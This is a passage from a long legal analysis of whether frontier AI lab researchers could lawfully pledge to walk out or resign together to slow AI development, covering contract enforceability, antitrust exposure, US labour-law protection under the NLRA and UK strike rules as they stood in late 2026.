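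The protesters had very different complaints. Students at Florida A&M University were worried about surveillance. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported anger in Colorado about data centres, cheating in exams and the shortage of jobs for young programmers. In Boston the head of a teachers' union called for "schools, not screens", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). A coalition this broad can pressure politicians, but a local ban on data centres might satisfy many of its members without stopping a lab from training its next model.

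A student who misses a lecture also doesn't disrupt OpenAI's work. The campaign still relied on lab employees, because Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* opened its case with their warnings. It quoted what Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon had written in September, along with Leo Gao's statement that "we need to slow down". By then Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, but Hubinger and Gao still worked at the labs.

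## Whether the pledge is lawful and could be enforced

Employees who sign an open letter owe each other nothing afterwards. Someone who quits under a pledge, however, loses her pay and may want to sue colleagues who signed but didn't quit. She would probably recover very little. The law matters more to organisers, who could be sued themselves.

### Whether the signers have a contract

A contract's terms must be definite enough for a court to tell whether somebody has broken them. Under the wording in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, each signer says "I will agree to walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for "at least K months". Filling in K wouldn't make this definite enough, because "advancement" has no clear boundary and "at least" sets no end date. "I will agree" is also a promise to agree to something later, which courts in California and England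 generally don't enforce. A clause with a named evaluator, a deadline and a three-month limit, like the sample given earlier, would be much more definite.

Each signer must also get something in exchange for her promise, and her colleagues' promises can count, even if she has never met them. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), yacht owners entering a regatta had each written to the club's secretary to accept its rules. After one yacht sank another, the House of Lords held that the owners had a contract with each other. People who accept the same terms through a pledge site are in a similar position.

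Signers' freedom to withdraw is a bigger obstacle to enforcement. Lawyers call a promise illusory if the person making it can drop it whenever she likes, and such a promise gives her colleagues nothing in return for theirs. If the site lets signers withdraw until the threshold is reached, they have no contract before then.

English courts also ask whether people intended to create legal relations. They presume so in business deals and presume the opposite among family and friends, but a pledge between colleagues fits neither category well. American courts ask how a reasonable person would understand the words. Both will normally respect a plain sentence saying that the promise is binding in honour only, so organisers can settle the matter by including one.

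In contract law the trigger is a condition, so if ten of the 100 signatures turn out to be false, the condition has not been met and the other ninety signatories are free to keep working. Organisers could avoid that argument by making the trustees' count final.

Even if the pledge isn't a contract, a signer in California could argue that she resigned because she reasonably relied on her colleagues' promises. California courts can enforce such promises as far as justice requires, but English law generally doesn't allow a claim on that basis alone. These rules are settled, but applying them to a pledge to quit is guesswork, because most of them come from disputes about sales, loans and gifts.

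### What a court could order

Courts don't order people to work, and a California statute says so expressly. An order to stay away from work is easier to imagine. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court wouldn't make an opera singer perform at the theatre that had hired her, but it did forbid her to sing at a rival one. However, that theatre had hired her to sing exclusively for it, whereas co-workers who pledge to quit together haven't hired each other. A judge is very unlikely to order a researcher to resign from a lawful job, or to stay at home, because she promised her co-workers that she would.

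American labour law also protects people who change their minds about striking. In *NLRB v. Granite State Joint Board* (1972), textile workers had voted to strike and approved a $2,000 fine for any member who helped the company. Some later resigned from the union and went back to work. The Supreme Court held that the union couldn't fine them, because a worker must "be free to refrain in November from the actions he endorsed in May". The ruling applies to labour organisations, and a pledge group that bargains over working conditions might count as one. British unions can't discipline members for refusing to strike either.

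Damages are lawful but hard to prove. Suppose one of 100 signers keeps working, and this lowers the chance of a pause from 40% to 39%. The other 99 have lost pay, but they would have lost it even if she had quit too. If a pause were worth $100,000 to each of them, the one-point drop would be a loss of $1,000 each, or $99,000 in total. No plaintiff could prove the size of the drop or the dollar value of a pause, and California allows contract damages only when they are "clearly ascertainable in both their nature and origin". If sixty people kept working, the other forty would have a better claim, because they could say that they would never have quit without the others. They would still have to show how much of their loss each person who stayed had caused.

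The signers could instead agree in advance on a sum that anyone who breaks the pledge must pay. California courts uphold such a clause unless the defaulter shows that it was unreasonable when she signed. The sum must bear some relation to the harm that the signers could have expected from a breach. If it is meant only to frighten them into complying, it is a penalty and void. A researcher on $1 million a year keeps $250,000 in pay by breaking a three-month pledge, so the sum would have to be well above the $99,000 in the example to change her mind. A court might uphold a smaller sum that would not deter her.

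English law is more willing to enforce an agreed charge for breaking a contract. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the driver's delay had cost the operator nothing. The court held that the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free and that the charge wasn't out of proportion to it. It is an open question whether colleagues have a legitimate interest in holding each other to a pledge to quit.

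Companies that promise each other that they will pause would face a similar difficulty. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, point out that a developer could pay the contractual fine and carry on.

### The promise not to join a rival

Strikers might also take their skills to a rival lab. To prevent this during company pauses, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends giving capabilities staff early warning, other projects or several years of paid time off. Pledge organisers might want signers to promise not to build frontier models elsewhere for, say, a year.

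That promise would probably be void in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints on former employees. The legislature added that interpretation to the statute, effective in 2024.

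Almost all the cases concern promises to an employer. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the same court applied a more lenient reasonableness test to restraints between two businesses. A promise between co-workers falls between these categories, and courts haven't settled which test would apply. The strict test seems more likely, because the promise limits where an employee may work. The pledge's main promise, to stop capability work for three months, could be challenged for the same reason. The statute voids only the part of a contract that imposes the restraint, so organisers should put the promise about rivals in a separate clause that a court could strike out alone.

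Employees should also be careful about attaching money to the pledge. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), California's supreme court struck down a rule that ended a retired employee's pension if he joined a competitor. A deposit that a researcher forfeits for joining a rival lab would be open to the same objection. A monthly grant from a charity, paid only while she stays out of frontier work, looks safer because she hasn't already earned the money.

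Employers should not help write this clause either. If managers arranged the employees' promise, it could look like a no-poach agreement, in which companies promise not to hire each other's staff. The law firm WSGR lists no-poach agreements among those covered by the federal antitrust guidelines of January 2025.

English courts enforce reasonable restraints on work, so they might enforce a pledge that kept signers from working for only a short time. But in *Hilton v Eckersley* (1855), the court refused to enforce a bond that committed mill owners, on a penalty of £500, to follow the majority's decisions on wages, hours and suspending work. Parliament later exempted trade unions' rules from the restraint of trade doctrine, but an informal group of signers may not qualify as a union.

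### Deposits, held resignations and published names

Because courts would offer so little help, organisers might look for a penalty that takes effect without a lawsuit, such as forfeiting a deposit held by a third party. An employee who broke the pledge would have to sue to get her money back, and admit publicly that she had broken her word. She might win, since California's supreme court held in *Freedman v. The Rector* (1951) that even deliberate defaulters can recover any amount beyond the harm they caused. Forfeited deposits would look more like compensation if they were divided among the people who walked out than if they went to charity. Escrow companies need a licence in California, so a lawyer's client account would be a simpler place to keep the money.

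A resignation letter held by an agent is lawful too, because an at-will employee may resign whenever she likes. But she can normally withdraw the agent's authority at any time before he delivers the letter, for example by calling him or by writing to her manager that the letter is no longer valid. Once he has delivered it, the employer needn't take her back, and in England she usually can't withdraw her notice without the employer's consent.

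Organisers could publish the names of signers who fail to quit without going to court or spending money. Truth is a defence to defamation, but an organiser could be liable for wrongly listing someone who was ill or never signed. British data protection law gives special protection to information about political opinions and philosophical beliefs. If organisers rely on a signer's consent to use such information, she can withdraw it at any time, so a signer in London might be able to stop them from publishing her name.

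| Substitute | Main legal weakness | Likely effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | A court may treat the excess over real harm as a penalty | Puts off people with little cash, and anyone who fears a payment record |
| Held resignation | The signer can revoke it until delivery | Puts off most people, especially visa holders |
| Published names | Mistakes, and withdrawn consent in the UK | Puts off those who want lasting anonymity |

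Publishing signers' names is the safest of these options if the trustees check each name first. A held resignation is the strongest, but it suits only people who intend to leave for good, not those planning a temporary walkout. A small deposit could be optional, and the site could report how many signers had paid one.

### Lawsuits against organisers

A company that can't easily punish 100 researchers might sue the five people who recruited them to the pledge. The law against inducing a breach of contract grew out of the opera singer's case. Her first theatre also sued the rival that had lured her away, and the court allowed the claim in *Lumley v Gye* (1853).

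At-will employment weakens this claim in California, because an employee who resigns hasn't broken her contract. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the state's supreme court held that persuading at-will staff to quit is unlawful only if the persuader also does something independently wrongful. The two lawyers who lost that case had left their firm without notice and taken staff with them, but they had also destroyed computer files and misused confidential information. An organiser who asks people to resign is therefore fairly safe, provided she doesn't also ask them for confidential information, such as what their lab is training.

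Many employment contracts forbid employees from soliciting colleagues to leave. A California appeal court struck down such a clause in *AMN Healthcare v. Aya* (2018), but an earlier decision had upheld one, and the state's supreme court hasn't resolved the conflict. Asking a colleague to strike is also different from asking them to leave.

Senior staff take a greater risk because company officers owe their employer a duty of loyalty. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the president of a publishing company was liable after he secretly helped a competitor recruit his staff. A vice-president who secretly organised a walkout would also be using her position against the company, though not to enrich a competitor. Officers who support a pledge could reduce this risk by leaving the recruiting to others.

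Organisers in London face more legal risk. British employees must by statute give at least a week's notice after their first month, and senior contracts often require three months. Anyone who persuades DeepMind's researchers to leave without notice is therefore inducing them to break their contracts. If the researchers work their notice, there is no breach. Google could also put them on garden leave, paying them to stay at home and away from rivals until the notice runs out, which would partly achieve the pledge's aim.

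Striking normally breaks a British employment contract. Organisers are protected only if they act in a trade dispute, and a union must hold a ballot before it calls a strike. A trade dispute must relate wholly or mainly to matters such as pay, conditions or dismissals. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), broadcasting staff threatened to block transmission of the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, though Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the staff had demanded a contractual right to refuse such work. Judges in the House of Lords later doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into a trade dispute so easily. A strike at DeepMind to prevent human extinction would face the same difficulty, while a strike over researchers' own jobs would have a better chance of protection.

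### Why companies may not agree to slow down

Antitrust law can apply to a pledge even if it is called non-binding, because the law covers informal understandings as well as contracts. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors simply to limit output.

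A mutual pause could fall into that group, as Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. He sees little risk in a lab pausing alone, more in labs signing separate contracts with a shared auditor, and a high risk in a formal pact. The features that would make a pause hold, such as verification and consequences for cheating, would also prove that the companies had an agreement. Safety may be no defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that courts would view companies much more favourably if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own development timetable.

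On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. They say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements rather than leaked documents, and it cites Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Altman had replied to that request that OpenAI needn't wait for a waiver. As of December, no court appears to have ruled on whether there was an illegal agreement.

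The plaintiffs may also be relying on a letter that employees wrote. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they date the coordination to a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and it describes the leading labs as the signatories. The same words appear in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter reprinted by thezvi, which individual employees signed, including Amodei. If the plaintiffs mean that letter, they are treating a staff letter as evidence of a deal between companies, and a pledge with a joint trigger would be much stronger evidence.

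AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators also tried to add an AI exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Officials were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

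### Why workers may

American courts once applied the Sherman Act to workers too. After a hatters' union organised a boycott of a Connecticut manufacturer, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loewe v. Lawlor* (1908) that he could sue its members under the Act. They eventually owed about $250,000 between them, and some risked losing their homes and savings.

Congress responded in section 6 of the Clayton Act (1914) by declaring that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce" and that antitrust law doesn't forbid labour organisations. Courts read the section narrowly, and in 1932 Congress passed the Norris–LaGuardia Act, which barred federal judges from issuing injunctions against most peaceful strikes in labour disputes. The Supreme Court read the two laws together in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), a prosecution of carpenters' union leaders. Their union had struck and boycotted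 a brewery in a dispute over which union's members should do certain work. The court held that a union is exempt from antitrust law while it acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups, and that judges may not weigh the "selfishness or unselfishness" of its aims.

Labor's exemption from antitrust law clearly covers strikes at competing companies. In 2023 the United Auto Workers struck General Motors, Ford and Stellantis at the same time, cutting output at all three. Scott Alexander is therefore right in Astral Codex Ten that agreements between workers get less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between their employers. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies when workers want to stop the product itself.

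In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. Longshoremen* (1982), dockers refused to load cargo for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The Supreme Court held that the Norris–LaGuardia Act still protected them despite their political motive. But the dockers and their employer also disagreed about a no-strike clause, which the court could treat as an ordinary labour dispute. Researchers at the AI labs may have no such clause. In a companion case, the court held that the same refusal was an illegal secondary boycott under a different statute, because it hurt neutral companies to punish the Soviet Union. Signers who ask their own employer to stop its training avoid that problem.

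*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) shows that a boycott outside the exemption can be illegal. About 100 lawyers who did most of the court-appointed criminal defence work in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city soon agreed to pay $35 an hour. The lawyers ran their own practices and were not city employees. The Supreme Court held that their boycott was automatically illegal price-fixing, regardless of how good the cause was or how low the old fees were.

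The lawyers also claimed freedom of speech. The court distinguished them from the Black residents of Mississippi whose boycott of white merchants it had protected in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), because the residents wanted equal rights and the lawyers wanted more money. Most signers of a pause pledge would lose money by it, so they resemble the residents more than the lawyers. That helps their free-speech defence, which is strongest for people who gain nothing, but weakens their claim to the labour exemption, which is strongest for people protecting their own jobs. A signer who says that AI will automate her job and may also kill everyone has some claim to both, but no court has decided a case like hers.

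Organisers should be careful about who else signs, because contractors, academics and founders with their own companies may look more like the Washington lawyers than like employees. A federal appeal court held in 2022 that Puerto Rican jockeys were exempt even though they were independent contractors, but its rulings don't bind courts in California. The FTC took the same view in a policy statement in January 2025. Two commissioners dissented, according to WSGR, and one of them, Ferguson, now runs the agency.

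### When executives want the walkout

Alexander suggests that workers could make these deals when "executives' hands are tied". His argument is weakest here, because unions can lose their antitrust exemption by combining with non-labour groups. In *Allen Bradley v. Local 3* (1945), an electrical workers' union joined with contractors and manufacturers to keep outside equipment out of New York City. The union would have been exempt if it had acted alone, but it lost the exemption by helping businesses control the market. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a union may seek the same terms from every employer, but loses the exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose those terms on others.

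These cases suggest the following answers for a pledge. Only the first is close to settled.

| What happens | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Staff at several labs strike over their own jobs | Exempt |
| They strike for a general pause, without executives' help | Probably exempt, but untested |
| A chief executive says publicly that he sympathises | Probably still exempt, though plaintiffs would quote him |
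| OpenAI's managers ask their staff to arrange a strike at Anthropic | Exemption probably lost |
| Executives at both labs agree to pause and ask staff to provide the excuse | A deal between companies, with staff possibly liable for helping |

Alexander also expects any sanctions to be weak. That may be true for a few researchers with a novel argument, since prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for secret cartels. But private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, as the subscribers' lawsuit already does, and each participant in an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole amount. Plaintiffs would have reason to sue researchers who own valuable shares.

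Even if the walkout is exempt from antitrust law, the settlement is risky. A separate exemption can protect agreements between workers and employers, but courts have mostly limited it to wages, hours and working conditions, according to PYMNTS, which covers payments and competition law. PYMNTS gives the example of grocery chains that shared profits during a strike and failed to persuade a court that this was part of bargaining. A promise to stop training a model is even less closely related to wages than that profit sharing was.

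Sending every lab the same demand on the same day is especially risky if each can answer "We will if they will", because a court could infer an agreement among the labs. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking each for the same restrictions. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to infer that the distributors had agreed with each other, although nobody proved that they had spoken to each other. Signers who pass conditional promises between companies could create the agreement that the companies' lawyers are trying to avoid.

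Each lab's staff could instead demand a pause that doesn't depend on the other labs' answers, though their employer would find this demand harder to accept. They could also demand that their employer support a law requiring all the labs to pause. Felstead notes that obeying a law is not a conspiracy, and companies are generally free to lobby for one together.

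## Whether an employer could dismiss the signers

A signer is much more likely to lose her job than to be sued. As an at-will employee, she can be dismissed unless a law forbids it. The law most likely to protect her is section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, which gives employees a right to act together to bargain with their employer or for other "mutual aid or protection". Employees have this right even without a union, according to *Employee Rights*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the Act.

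Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees' activity only if it is both concerted and for mutual aid or protection, as Berger explains in *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness*. A hundred colleagues who sign the same pledge are clearly acting in concert. Whether they are seeking mutual aid or protection depends on what they demand, and some of them may have no section 7 rights.

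### Senior researchers

The Act excludes supervisors. A person is a supervisor if she has authority to make even one kind of decision about other employees, such as hiring, dismissing, promoting, disciplining or assigning work to them, or to effectively recommend one, and uses independent judgment in doing so. A researcher who directs only AI agents isn't a supervisor, because the agents aren't employees.

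Courts also exclude managerial employees, who make and carry out their employer's policies. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court excluded professors who in effect ran their university's academic affairs. But it noted that engineers who lead project teams still count as employees, even if they plan the work and evaluate the team's members. So a researcher who designs a training run within somebody else's plan is probably covered, while one who decides which models the lab will train, or whose hiring recommendations the lab normally follows, probably isn't. Job titles don't determine who is excluded, and the employer has to prove that an exclusion applies.

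A lab can lawfully dismiss a supervisor merely for signing. This is a serious gap, because the people whose absence would hurt a lab most are often those who run teams. In *Parker-Robb Chevrolet* (1982), the NLRB allowed a narrow exception for supervisors who refuse to break labour law. It could protect a research manager dismissed for refusing to interrogate her team about the pledge, but not one dismissed for signing it.

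### Which demands concern working conditions

Section 7 protects employees who pursue some causes beyond their own workplace. In the leading case, *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), a Texas paper company refused to let workers hand out a union newsletter outside working hours and away from working areas. The newsletter opposed writing an anti-union law into the state constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The workers already earned more than the proposed minimum, but the U.S. Supreme Court still held that section 7 protected the newsletter, because the minimum wage influences other wages. It also held that employees may support the staff of other companies, which helps the signers of a pledge that covers several labs.

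The Court assumed that at some point the connection to employees' interests becomes too "attenuated" and left the Board to decide where that point is. In a footnote, it added that the permissible form of an activity may depend on its aim, and quoted a scholar's argument that economic pressure deserves less protection when the employer has no control over the issue. Lab employees who write to Congress about AI and their jobs are therefore safer than those who strike until Congress acts. Two years before *Eastex*, the Ninth Circuit's *Kaiser Engineers v. National Labor Relations Board* (1976) had protected engineers who wrote to legislators about an immigration policy they thought threatened their jobs.

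A demand that a lab pause all frontier training is within the employer's control, but it is still the hardest demand to protect because the signers mainly want to keep the public safe. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home. The Board majority held that section 7 didn't cover the call because the nurses made it for the residents' sake, not over their own working conditions. Researchers who want a pause to prevent human extinction are in a similar position, since they share that risk with everyone else.

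The second demand has two parts, staffing the safety team and protecting employees who object. Protection from punishment for refusing dangerous work or criticising a release is about discipline, which is an ordinary working condition. Staffing is also a working condition if the team is overworked or has to meet impossible deadlines, and under *Eastex* colleagues elsewhere in the company could support a demand for more staff. A pretraining researcher who wants more alignment staff only because she thinks the next model is dangerous has a much weaker case.

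A demand to bargain over the automation of researchers' own jobs is the most likely to be protected, because few things matter more to employees than keeping their jobs. In *Renton News Record* (1962), the Board held that newspapers should have bargained with a union before introducing a printing process that eliminated its members' jobs. A lab without a union has no duty to bargain, so it could refuse to discuss automation with its researchers, but it couldn't lawfully dismiss them for asking.

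Scott Alexander's claim that many safety aims double as workplace issues is therefore right about automation and protection for objectors, but doubtful about outside audits of models. Organisers also can't rely on labelling a safety aim a workplace issue. The nurses lost because of their reasons for calling, and a lab's lawyers would look for the signers' reasons in the pledge and their messages. If those reasons are all about extinction, adding a sentence about jobs at the last minute won't help much. The remedy has to fit the complaint too. Researchers worried about automation would more naturally ask for a year's notice before the company replaces a team than for a six-month halt to all training.

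Signers in California might be able to fall back on sections 1101 and 1102 of the state's Labor Code, which bar employers from controlling employees' political activities or using the threat of dismissal to influence them. In 1979 the state's supreme court interpreted "political activity" to include campaigning for a cause. A signer, even a supervisor, could argue that supporting a pause is political. No court has tested this argument on a pledge like this, and it wouldn't excuse her from doing her job.

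### Signing, and threatening to resign

If the demand concerns working conditions, section 7 protects people who sign a pledge to stop work over it. A lab couldn't lawfully dismiss them or threaten to punish them for signing.

A pledge to resign needs more careful wording. In 1952 six office workers at a Los Angeles cargo terminal signed a letter of resignation, effective twelve days later, "in lieu of satisfactory cost of living increases". The company hired replacements and sent the workers away four days early. Four returned on the day named in the letter and asked to work, but the company refused. In *Crescent Wharf* (1953), the NLRB ruled for the company. The Board had previously protected employees who threatened to resign unless their employer met certain conditions. But this letter had no express condition and no labour dispute had preceded it, so the Board treated it as a plain resignation.

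This gives signers a legal reason to prefer a trigger that includes the employer's refusal to pause. If a pledge to resign takes effect once enough people sign, as the stoppage in the May 2026 proposal would, the employer can do nothing to prevent the resignations, and the Board may see the signers as people who have decided to leave. Organisers should present the demand first and repeat the condition in every resignation letter that the trustees hold.

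Someone who resigns unconditionally stops being an employee, and her lab needn't rehire her. The NLRB makes an exception when an employer forces someone to resign, for example by telling her to give up her section 7 rights or leave. If a lab ordered staff to withdraw from a protected pledge or quit, the NLRB could treat their resignations as dismissals.

### Walking out

The main precedent for a walkout by workers without a union is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962). On a January morning in 1959, the furnace that heated a Baltimore machine shop was broken and the temperature outside had fallen to 11°F. Seven of the eight machinists on the shift went home, and the company's president dismissed them for breaking a rule against leaving without permission.

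The Court upheld an order to reinstate the machinists with back pay, even though they had no union and had made no specific demand that morning, and the company was already repairing the furnace. A company can't override section 7 with a rule that requires permission to strike, and judges don't ask whether a walkout was wise. The principle still helps workers without unions. Quackenboss, Larkin and Marsteller (2017) describe a judge's ruling for three maintenance workers dismissed by an Alabama car factory for walking out over holiday schedules.

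The Court said section 7 doesn't protect some forms of action, including violence, breach of contract and "indefensible" disloyalty. The disloyalty case, from 1953, involved television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. A strike leaflet calling a lab's model a threat to humanity should therefore also explain what the strikers want changed at work.

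Even in a protected strike, an employer can hire replacements and keep them after the strike ends. The rule comes from *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938). When radio operators in San Francisco struck, the company filled their places with staff from other cities, some of whom wanted to stay. The Supreme Court said the company could keep these replacements, but could not refuse to take back particular strikers because of their union activity. The rule doesn't apply to a strike that the employer provoked by breaking labour law.

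Under *Laidlaw* (1968), replaced strikers who offer unconditionally to return remain employees and are normally entitled to the next suitable openings. Alexander therefore overstates the employer's power when he concedes in Astral Codex Ten that a company can fire strikers once it has filled their jobs. The right helps little at a shrinking factory with few openings, but a lab that hires researchers every month would soon have to take many of the strikers back. However, if the strike is over something section 7 doesn't cover, the lab can dismiss everyone who took part.

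### Coming to work and doing only safety tasks

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* would let signers come to work but refuse everything except safety projects. This is legally riskier than staying at home, even though it looks like the mildest option.

American labour law generally treats a refusal of some tasks as a partial strike, which section 7 doesn't protect. In 1946 a federal appeals court heard the case of Montgomery Ward employees in Kansas City who refused to process orders from a Chicago branch where staff were on strike, but were willing to do the rest of their work. The court held that they could strike, but could not stay on the job and choose which of their employer's instructions to follow. Unlike a full striker, who gives up her pay, a partial striker expects her employer to keep paying her while she works on her own terms.

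If a pretraining researcher spent three months testing models for deception against her manager's orders, she would be in the same position as those clerks, and her lab could dismiss her for refusing assigned work, even if her demand was about automation. An alignment researcher whose job is already safety work has nothing to refuse until her manager gives her a different task. Anyone can also ask for a transfer, and if the manager agrees, there is no strike.

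Repeated short stoppages carry a related risk. In 2019 the Board ruled against Walmart workers who had taken part in a series of brief strikes, because it saw the strikes as part of a plan to stop and start work repeatedly. Organisers who begin with a one-day stoppage could face the same problem if they hold one every month for the same demand.

### Abnormally dangerous work

Under section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act (1947), employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their place of employment aren't on strike, so they can stop even if their contract bans strikes. *Labor Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, discusses workers who buffed metal and left when a blower failed to clear dust and cool their room. The NLRB held that section 502 protected them despite a no-strike clause. Frontier researchers may not have such a clause, but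 if section 502 covers them, it could also prevent their employer from replacing them permanently.

In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court held that sincere fear isn't enough and required "ascertainable, objective evidence" of the danger. In a later case about workers exposed to depleted uranium, the Board accepted that a slower danger could count, but an appeals court refused to enforce its decision. A forecast that a future model has a 10% chance of killing everyone is much less concrete than exposure to uranium, and experts dispute it.

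Section 502 also requires the danger to be at the place of employment. If a rogue model would kill people all over the world, the lab's office is not abnormally dangerous, and a researcher would be no safer at home. Alexander reaches much the same conclusion about section 7, although the rule he states is not settled law. Section 502 would fit better if a lab asked employees to work beside a robot that had already injured somebody, but few pledge signers are worried about that.

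### The Board in late 2026

The NLRB is also less favourable to workers bringing a novel case than it was two years ago. It had no quorum for eleven months of 2025, according to Labor Relations Update (2026). On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed James Macy, a Republican, by 51 votes to 47, and gave David Prouty, a Democrat, another term. Foley & Lardner's *Republicans Gain 3-1 Majority on National Labor Relations Board* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman, James Murphy, and Scott Mayer, formerly the chief labour counsel at Boeing. Frantz Ward's *With Recent NLRB Confirmations, the Table Is Set for Reconsideration* (2026) explains that by custom the Board overturns its precedents only with three votes, which the Republicans now have.

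The majority issued its first major decision, *Lion Elastomers III*, on 23 September, over Prouty's dissent. It restored a 2020 rule on employees who behave abusively during protected activity. The Board's lawyers must show that the activity contributed to the discipline, and the employer can still win by proving that it would have punished the same behaviour anyway, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB Goes On A Lion Hunt* (2026). A striker who swore at her manager in a meeting would therefore have less protection than before. National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026) predicts that the majority will reverse more of its predecessors' decisions.

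In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), Crystal Carey, general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, named several decisions she wants the Board to revisit. Employees can't bring a case before the Board unless her office takes it up. One of the decisions, *Miller Plastic* (2023), allowed a broader view of which activity is concerted. A narrower view shouldn't hurt a pledge with a hundred signatures, though it could matter to someone who complained alone. Another, *Stericycle*, made it easier to challenge workplace rules, perhaps including confidentiality rules that discourage staff from discussing their conditions.

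The Board can't overturn *Washington Aluminum* or *Eastex*, which are Supreme Court decisions. But *Eastex* lets the Board decide when a cause is too remote from employees' interests to be protected, and a pause pledge is most vulnerable on that question. The President also has more power over the Board than he used to. Butler Snow's *The NLRB in April 2026* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit held in December 2025 that he may remove members without cause. The present administration has ruled out a pause, so signers have little reason to expect its appointees to extend the law for them.

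### Whether scarcity is better protection

The legal remedies are weak, which supports Alexander's claim that scarce researchers hardly need the law. Andrias calls the Act's penalties "nearly nonexistent". An employee who wins usually gets her job back, with back pay minus whatever she earned elsewhere in the meantime, so the remedy is worth least to the people other companies most want to hire. If a researcher on $1 million a year finds an equally well-paid job after two months, her back pay is about $167,000, and the lab pays no fine.

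In *Thryv* (2022), the Board began ordering employers to cover other foreseeable losses. These orders might help a researcher who had to sell her house or move. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld one in 2025, but other courts have rejected them, and Carey wants the Board to reconsider.

Cases are also slow. Carey reported in August that her staff had finished 9,247 investigations since January and cut the number awaiting a decision in regional offices by more than half, but an investigation is only the first stage. In May 2026 the D.C. Circuit partly enforced the Board's 2024 ruling for four employees whom a Vermont software company had dismissed over a spreadsheet of their salaries, according to the NLRB (2026). SpaceX, which has since acquired xAI, dismissed a group of employees in 2022 after they circulated a letter criticising Elon Musk. In 2024 the NLRB's lawyers brought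 a case over eight of the dismissals, but SpaceX challenged the agency's constitutionality, and in 2025 an appeals court left the case on hold. More than three years after the dismissals, there was still no ruling on whether they were lawful.

Scarcity protects signers immediately, but only those the lab can't do without, and mostly when many act together. A lab that discovered the first ten signers of a pledge might dismiss them as easily as Google dismissed its protesters in 2024. Those ten would need legal protection most, but getting it might take years. Until the pledge reaches its threshold, keeping signers' names secret probably protects them better than scarcity or section 7.

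### Google DeepMind's staff in London

British employees have no equivalent of *Washington Aluminum*, because a protected strike needs a union ballot as well as a trade dispute. DeepMind staff voted in May to unionise, but that vote doesn't count as a strike ballot. After a ballot, the union must give Google at least ten days' notice of the strike, although it needn't name the strikers. For DeepMind's staff to strike on the day a pledge takes effect, the union would therefore have to hold the ballot well beforehand.

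If the union follows these rules, dismissing employees for taking part is automatically unfair. Until February 2026 this protection generally lasted only twelve weeks, about a week less than a three-month walkout, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the limit.

Employees who act on the pledge alone have far less protection. If any of the strikers belong to a union and no union has authorised the strike, it is unofficial, and the strikers generally lose the right to claim unfair dismissal. Google could then dismiss the organisers and keep everyone else. DeepMind's staff are joining a union, so an informal walkout there would probably be unofficial. Staff who want to act on a pledge would be safer getting the union's support first.

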